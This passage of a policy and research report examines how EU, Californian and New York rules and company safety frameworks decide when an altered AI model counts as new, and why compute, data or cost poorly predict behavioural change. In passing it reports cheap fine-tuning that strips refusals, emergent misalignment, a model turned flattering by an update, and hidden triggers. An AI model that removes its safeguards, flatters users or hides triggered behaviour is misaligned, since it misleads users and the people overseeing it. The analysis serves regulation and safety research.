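The Commission treats everything the original provider does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. This includes fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation and merging, before or after release and with any amount of compute. DeepSeek made both V3 and R1 from one pretrained model, so they count as the same model under this rule. Composer 2 would also have counted as the same model as Kimi K2.5 if Moonshot had trained it itself.

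In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, proposed a different rule in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The draft set fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10²⁴ for those concerning systemic risk. These applied to outside modifiers and, in much the same way, to the original provider, whose own changes could create a "distinct model".

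The lower draft threshold would have covered much smaller alterations. For example, the 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining behind the Southeast Asian version of Llama would take about 10²² FLOP on a model with 8 billion weights, which is three times the draft threshold. That is only 1.3 percent of the compute for an original trained on 15 trillion tokens, far below the final rule's threshold of one third.

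The draft also covered a modifier who starts from a model without systemic risk and brings the combined training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the resulting model, because the original provider had no duty to. The final version's section on modifiers omits this condition, although the Act's threshold still refers to cumulative compute.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, confirms that the compute threshold now applies only to downstream actors. The same training can therefore create a new model if an outsider does it but not if the original developer does. This difference is easier to understand given that the original provider already has duties that last as long as the model does. It must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. An outsider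 has no such duties until it legally becomes a provider.

### Enforcement and revisions

The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

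The Commission has apparently not revised the one-third rule since July 2025. A June 2026 report by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels, still relies on the text from that month. The AI Office has also published answers to companies' questions, including some about altered models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these answers tie a modifier's duties to how extensive the modification is and who has operational control of the resulting system. CADE adds that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

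### "Substantial modification" of a high-risk system

The AI Act has another test for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that this assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system changed in this way counts as new and needs another assessment. If someone other than the provider made the change, that person becomes the provider.

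CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer reconfigures it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. This is likely to be a substantial modification, regardless of how much compute the changes used, because the purpose, the data and the functions have all changed.

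Smaller changes to the same system are harder to classify. The retailer might apply it to every vacancy, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score that candidates need to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether such a change counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated, so a provider that described its future updates broadly will have fewer substantial modifications than one that made the same changes but described them narrowly.

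CERRE also describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not substantial on its own, but it changes the estimates that the alarm system receives, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

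The test is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, because they have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. A company that uses one to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged, because it has changed the assistant's purpose. It is unclear whether the same is true when staff in a personnel department only use a general assistant to summarise applications. It is even less clear when an agent starts doing high-risk work as part of a broader task that nobody intended to be high-risk.

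CERRE recommends exempting routine updates from the test, and suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series of reports, and all three would benefit from a narrow test. But the periodic checks would address a real weakness, since a provider could otherwise transform a system through steps that each look minor.

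These rules don't apply yet. In June 2026, the Council of member states gave final approval to a package of amendments that postpones them to late 2027 or 2028, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The AI Office is still preparing guidance on what counts as substantial.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Developers of models with systemic risk release new versions often, and repeating every safety assessment in full would take a lot of work. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, therefore allow a shortcut. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that has signed it can compare a model with a "safe reference model", typically one that has already passed the full assessment. The new model counts as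 "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The company finds no materially different ways in which the model could cause a systemic risk.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

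A model that qualifies doesn't need evaluation by independent outsiders. Its developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The comparison suits alterations that mostly reduce ability, such as quantisation or distillation into a smaller model. It is less reliable for changes in propensities. A model with emergent misalignment may have almost unchanged ability scores and so easily pass the benchmark condition. The last condition should exclude such a model, but only if the company knows about the bad behaviour from testing.

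After releasing a model, a signatory of the Code must update its report to the AI Office if a change seriously undermines the reasons for thinking the model's risks acceptable. Such changes can include further training, new tools or more thinking time. This requirement covers alterations like GPT-6 Astra's new harness, which falls outside the one-third rule because it involves no training.

### California and New York

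California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it through post-training, which matters more now that developers use so much compute for reinforcement learning.

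In California, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The phrase resembles the EU's "substantial modification", but California sets no test for it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Each of these companies therefore chooses its own criterion, although this also allows the criterion to change as the technology does.

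The law seems to leave out nearly all downstream modifiers, because it applies only to developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, add 2 × 10²⁵ of its own, and have no duties under the law, even though the total exceeds 10²⁶.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed that June explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if making them used more than $5 million worth of computing. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law's definitions and duties much closer to California's.

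An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have treated modifiers more like the EU does. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and costing more than $10 million became responsible for a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell below that fixed threshold, the result was a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it would not cause a catastrophe. Open-model developers objected strongly to being held responsible for what others did with their weights. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

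| Rule | When an outsider's alteration makes a new model | The developer's own alterations |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft, April 2025 | Above about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP (3 × 10²⁴ for systemic risk) | Similar thresholds |
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | Above a third of the original's compute | Always the same model |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | From 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the cost exceeds $10 million | Same threshold for fine-tuning |
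| SB 53, in force since 2026 | No separate rule | New report if "substantially modified" |

### When companies test again

The leading companies have also had to decide how much a model can change before old safety tests stop being valid, and their early policies set numerical thresholds. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements.

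All these triggers were stricter than the EU's rule in one respect, because they accounted for models becoming more capable without much additional compute. The time limits covered improvements in post-training, prompting and tools that would add very little to a count of operations.

The companies later moved towards judging the change itself. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an updated or distilled model needs a fresh assessment if its capabilities increase unexpectedly. A change in how people can use a model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, may also require one. This is sensible, because both steps let other people alter the model. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for another risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that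 relies more on risk reports published every few months.

A trigger based on capability is circular, because a company needs to test an altered model to find out whether it is capable enough to need testing. Companies can run quick tests on every version and save the expensive ones for versions that show a jump in capability. But looking for a jump can miss some problems, such as the flattery that followed the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

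### Should the law regulate modifiers at all?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, March 2025) examines the arguments about regulating those who modify existing models. The case for regulation is that modifiers can increase a model's capabilities or remove its safeguards, so rules that apply only to the original developer can fail. Even a developer that tested its model carefully may be unable to foresee what others will do with it, whereas the modifier knows what data it used and can test the result.

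The case against regulating those who modify models is mainly practical. Modifiers are numerous and varied, their number is growing quickly, and most of them do nothing dangerous. Regulators could hardly supervise them all, and the cost of compliance would fall hardest on small companies and discourage useful work. A narrow rule would avoid these problems but miss cheap alterations, and a rule broad enough to include them would also cover thousands of harmless chatbots.

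Governments could instead require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, such as by restricting which changes customers can make. They could also clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers, or publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for the original developers will be necessary. They think regulating modifiers directly may also be justified where the original developers can't prevent others from raising the risk to an unacceptable level.

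That condition describes open-weight models fairly well, since their developers lose control once the weights are public. Rules for the original developer of such a model work best before release, when the developer can still test what a determined modifier could achieve, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Regulating modifiers directly seems most useful when applied to companies like Cursor, which have the money to comply and customers who would benefit from the information. The one-third rule suits these companies reasonably well. It does little about someone who spends 20 cents removing a model's refusals in order to commit a crime, and a lower threshold wouldn't help much either, because such a person is unlikely to submit the required documents. Laws against the harmful act itself suit these cases better. In the AlienChat case, for example, the Shanghai court didn't have to decide whether the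 model was new.

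## Do computing power, data or cost predict how much a model will change?

Computing power, the amount of data and cost do not reliably predict how much an alteration will change a model. Regulators and companies would like to use simple measures like these because thorough tests of an altered model are slow and expensive. However, the same amount of training can transform a model or barely affect it, depending largely on what the training data contain. Comparing the old and new models' outputs predicts lost skills better, but this is possible only after at least some of the training has been done.

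### The proposed measures and a plan for testing them

Pacchiardi and colleagues call such measures proxies, and list which ones apply to each kind of alteration.

| Alteration | Cost | Compute | Amount and variety of data | Strength of the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Size of the update, number of weights changed |
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, plus features of the teacher model |
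| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Yes | How strongly the method suppresses the material |
| Pruning | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method | How much the method removes |
| Quantisation | No | No | No | How coarsely the method rounds |

The "no" entries for quantisation are a slight simplification, because methods such as GPTQ and AWQ run some sample text through the model. But they use so little data and compute that neither would be a useful measure of how much the model will change.

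Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that only experiments can show whether a proxy predicts changes in behaviour. They propose a protocol with five steps:

1. Choose measures that describe the alteration, such as the number of bits in quantisation.
2. Design experiments that vary these measures systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each altered model's capability profile is from the original's.
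5. If one measure, or a combination, predicts that distance well enough, set a threshold for it that corresponds to the threshold chosen for the profile.

A researcher could round the weights of three models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and test whether the number of bits predicts how much their profiles change. Since nobody could test every method, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that regulators focus on the most popular ones, such as fine-tuning with LoRA, distillation and quantisation.

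No published study appears to have carried out the whole protocol. The closest, *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tried to predict the effects of pruning, quantisation and distillation from the settings used. It measured loss on maths, programming and question answering instead of capability profiles. Loss is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens of a correct answer. A rise of 0.69 nats per token, the unit used for loss, means that the probability of each correct token has halved on average.

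Their formula for pruning in maths and programming is

predicted rise in loss = A × ((1 − d) / 0.3)^γ

where d is the share of weights kept and γ sets how steeply the damage grows. A depends on the original model's size, its amount of pretraining and its starting loss. If γ were 3, for example, deleting 15 percent of the weights would do an eighth of the damage of deleting 30 percent.

Information about the original model improved predictions for only some skills. In one comparison, it cut the average error from 0.41 to 0.25 nats in maths and from 0.52 to 0.29 in programming, but raised it from 0.50 to 0.81 in question answering. The researchers also had to re-estimate the formula's constants for each model family and pruning method. When they compressed twelve public models in the same way, some changed about a hundred times as much as others. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that a method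 can be nearly lossless for one model but visibly weaken another's ability to follow instructions. A single threshold based on compression settings would therefore treat very different changes alike.

### How to count training compute

The EU's threshold for altered models is based on training compute. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per training token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition that each weight takes part in when the model processes a token. The other four come from working out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as many operations.

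If further training leaves the model's size unchanged, the 6 and the number of weights P cancel out:

share of compute = (6 × P × new tokens) / (6 × P × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

A company can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed it achieves. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent.

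Decisions about which compute to count can matter more than that error. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. It is unclear whether this includes the compute used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning. For models with systemic risk, the total includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the company later discards. In both cases, a student model's total excludes the compute used to train its teacher, although the teacher's quality strongly affects what the student learns.

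The training method also affects how much compute a modification uses. Thinking Machines found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67 percent of the compute, because it skips most of the computation for updating the original weights. A company using LoRA could therefore train on about 50 percent more tokens before reaching the EU threshold.

### Four alterations compared

We can estimate compute shares for four alterations described earlier:

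- **Ten harmful examples.** Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. If the ten examples averaged 400 tokens and the training went through them five times, it used 20,000 tokens, or a hundred-millionth of the original amount.
- **s1.** Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. At the speed the Commission assumes for this type of chip, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The original Qwen model has 32.5 billion weights and trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which takes 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The share is therefore about 3.5 millionths, or less if the chips were often idle.
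- **DeepSeek-R1.** The extra training cost 5.3 percent as much as DeepSeek-V3.
- **Composer 2.** Cursor says it supplied about three quarters of the total compute, which is three times as much as the original model used. This figure depends on a brief remark that news outlets reported differently.

| Alteration | Share of original compute | Compared with the one-third threshold | Change found |
|---|---|---|---|
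| Ten harmful examples, Llama 2 | 0.000001% | About 33 million times lower | Very harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50% |
| s1 | 0.00035% | About 95,000 times lower | AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5%, by cost | About 6 times lower | AIME 2024 score was 79.8%, against 39.2% for V3 |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | 9 times higher | CursorBench score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 |

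These tests measure different things, so the table doesn't show how the four changes rank by size. All four are substantial, but only Composer 2 crosses the threshold. A threshold low enough to include the change made with ten harmful examples would also include practically every fine-tuned model, most of which are harmless.

A training run's relative cost can differ greatly from its relative compute. The cost figure for DeepSeek-R1, for example, probably overstates its share of compute. R1-Zero, the experimental model that accounted for most of the cost, made about 5.3 million attempts at problems. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, that is 53 billion tokens, or 0.36 percent of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3. Including the operations needed to generate the attempts, R1-Zero would have used about 0.5 percent as much compute as V3's pretraining. Yet it cost 3.6 percent as much as V3. Chips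 generate text much less efficiently than they process existing text, which could explain the gap.

Cost has other weaknesses as a measure. Weakening GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cost only about 20 cents, and a fixed dollar limit would allow more training as computing became cheaper.

### Equal compute with opposite results

Experiments that hold compute constant are stronger evidence than comparisons between unrelated models. Vetter and colleagues trained some models on subtly harmful answers and others on good answers in the same fields, with about the same amount of training. The models trained on harmful answers often became misaligned, while the others almost never did, so one could not have predicted from compute which models would become misaligned.

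Cheng and colleagues found a similar contrast in distillation. They trained three small Gemma models on about 200,000 tokens each. When training went through the same small set of examples about twelve times, question-answering loss rose by 0.29, 2.55 and 4.85 nats, with the biggest increase in the largest model. With nine times as much distinct data and the same total number of tokens, loss fell by about one nat in all three models.

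In another of their experiments, they changed only the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and kept the data and compute the same. Doubling it increased the damage to maths and programming about tenfold. At the lower rate, a model with a billion weights lost almost nothing in those two skills and improved in question answering.

The amount of distinct data is generally no better than compute at predicting how much a model will change, although it made a large difference in the Gemma experiment. Training on ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, while training on thousands of maths problems may leave them almost intact. The variety of the data is also an unreliable predictor, since the *s1* examples chosen only for variety brought no gain on AIME.

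A training method that uses more compute can do less damage to a model's other skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Supervised fine-tuning raised its Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning, which needs extra compute to generate answers at every step, raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Further experiments suggested that the model kept its other skills because it was trained on its own recent answers. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote a new set of training answers before each pass through the data.

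### How many weights change, and by how much

The number of weights trained mainly limits how much a model can learn. Thinking Machines compared LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. At first, they all learned at almost the same speed, and the smaller ones fell behind only when they ran out of capacity. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) had already found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on very large datasets but did less damage to existing skills.

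Most fine-tuning stays well below this limit, especially in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied roughly 5.3 million bits of information about right and wrong answers. Thinking Machines notes that even a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for a model that large has more trained weights than that, and predicts that LoRA could reproduce the result. If so, judging by the number of trained weights would greatly underestimate one of the best-known changes to any model.

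Two adapters of similar size can also learn different amounts. Thinking Machines placed an adapter with 250 million weights in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. It learned less than one with 240 million weights in the layers that process each token separately.

A difference that seems to come from the number of weights trained can also come from other settings, such as the learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. An initial comparison was inconclusive, but after the researchers chose a suitable learning rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.45 percent and full fine-tuning 84.07 percent, averaged over 15 runs each.

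Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the distance a model's weights move is only weakly linked to how much the model forgets. Some models forgot little despite large changes to their weights, and others forgot a lot after small ones. Counts of how many weights changed can also be misleading, because in their experiments the 16-bit number format rounded many small updates to zero. This made reinforcement learning appear to alter only a small share of the weights, as earlier work had suggested. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same but the updates were no longer confined to a few weights.

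### How far the outputs move

Shenfeld and colleagues had more success with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's. For a single question, it is

divergence = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

where the sum covers every possible answer. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and the original model gives each of them half the time. After some training, the model gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent:

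0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.02

Different training might produce a model that gives A 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent. Its divergence is 1.61, about 80 times as large, because it has almost stopped giving an answer that the original gave often. Both models are always right, so they would score the same on an accuracy test.

The researchers first tried this measure on a very small network that could recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so there were many equally good ways to do the task. They then measured how much of its ability to recognise clothing the network had lost. The table shows how much of the variation in this forgetting each measure accounted for.

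| Measure | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Divergence between old and new outputs | 96% |
| Total difference between the two sets of probabilities | 80% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the training answers were chosen to teach the task with the least possible divergence from the original model's outputs. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning protects old skills because it keeps the outputs close to the original's.

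The link was weaker in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, divergence explained 71 percent of the variation. They attribute the weaker link to noise in their measurements. However, *Retaining by Doing* reports that the link did not always hold in its experiments, which used other tasks and models with up to 8 billion weights. Nobody has shown that it holds in the largest models.

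A developer can calculate divergence from prompts for the new task alone, without testing every old skill, and can track it during training and stop if it rises too far. But a regulator can't use it to predict which planned alterations will matter. These studies tested divergence mainly as a predictor of lost skills, so it may be less useful for changes in character. For example, a model with a hidden trigger could have low divergence on every prompt that lacks the trigger.

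### Predicting a change before training

Some recent work tries to predict side effects from the original model. In their study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations before any harmful training, on 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions from a test of harmfulness. They used these activations to predict how well aligned the model's answers would be after that training, and the predictions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. Similarly, Li and colleagues found more misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the training data.

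Such predictions show where misalignment is likely to appear once a model has learned it, but not whether a new dataset will cause it. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the original model alone determined the outcome, every harmful dataset would affect the same questions equally, which did not happen.

A developer can also examine the data, but machine-learning researchers who did so in the experiment by Ye and colleagues predicted side effects only slightly better than chance. A frontier model did considerably better. The experiment covered only behaviours chosen in advance, and a side effect that nobody has thought of would be harder to find.

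Training a small model first may currently be the most practical way to predict how much a larger one will change. Ye and colleagues selected datasets for their effect on a model with 1.7 billion weights, and many of these datasets also affected models of other families and sizes. A small trial could therefore catch many side effects at little cost, but finding none would not guarantee that a much larger model was safe.

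Pacchiardi and colleagues considered a stricter approach, in which a developer would calculate in advance an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. They knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that one would appear soon.

### What compute is still good for

Despite these failures, compute has advantages for a regulator. A company can estimate it before training starts, using figures it already needs to plan the work. It also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Among models trained from scratch, those trained with more compute generally have broader abilities, so compute is a reasonable first guide to how capable a new model will be.

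Compute also limits how much new knowledge an alteration can add. Training on ten examples can remove a model's refusals, but ten examples contain far too little information to teach it a new language or a branch of science. A company that uses a third of the original compute on further training almost certainly wants a substantial change and will probably get one. Heavy use of compute is therefore good evidence of a substantial change, but light use is weak evidence that the model has stayed the same.

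The European Commission acknowledges much of this. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", offers the one-third threshold only as an indication, and says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could also use easily.

The threshold does not cover most of the low-compute changes that researchers have found, including lost refusals, bad character traits learned from narrow data, and reasoning skills that a short training run brings out. It also misses edits that involve almost no training, such as quantisation to very few bits or the deletion of a single important weight. It leaves out everything that happens after training, such as new tools or more thinking time. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys laws with compute thresholds and finds that none of them imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. It cites work by Pistillo and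 Villalobos on how a developer could reach leading capabilities while staying below such thresholds, for example by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or giving a model much more time to think.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because harmful and harmless alterations often use the same amount of compute. A rule could combine compute with evidence of what the alteration did. Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid legal test of this general kind, which includes compute, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. For alterations that use little compute, the useful evidence would have to come from the training data and tests of the altered model.
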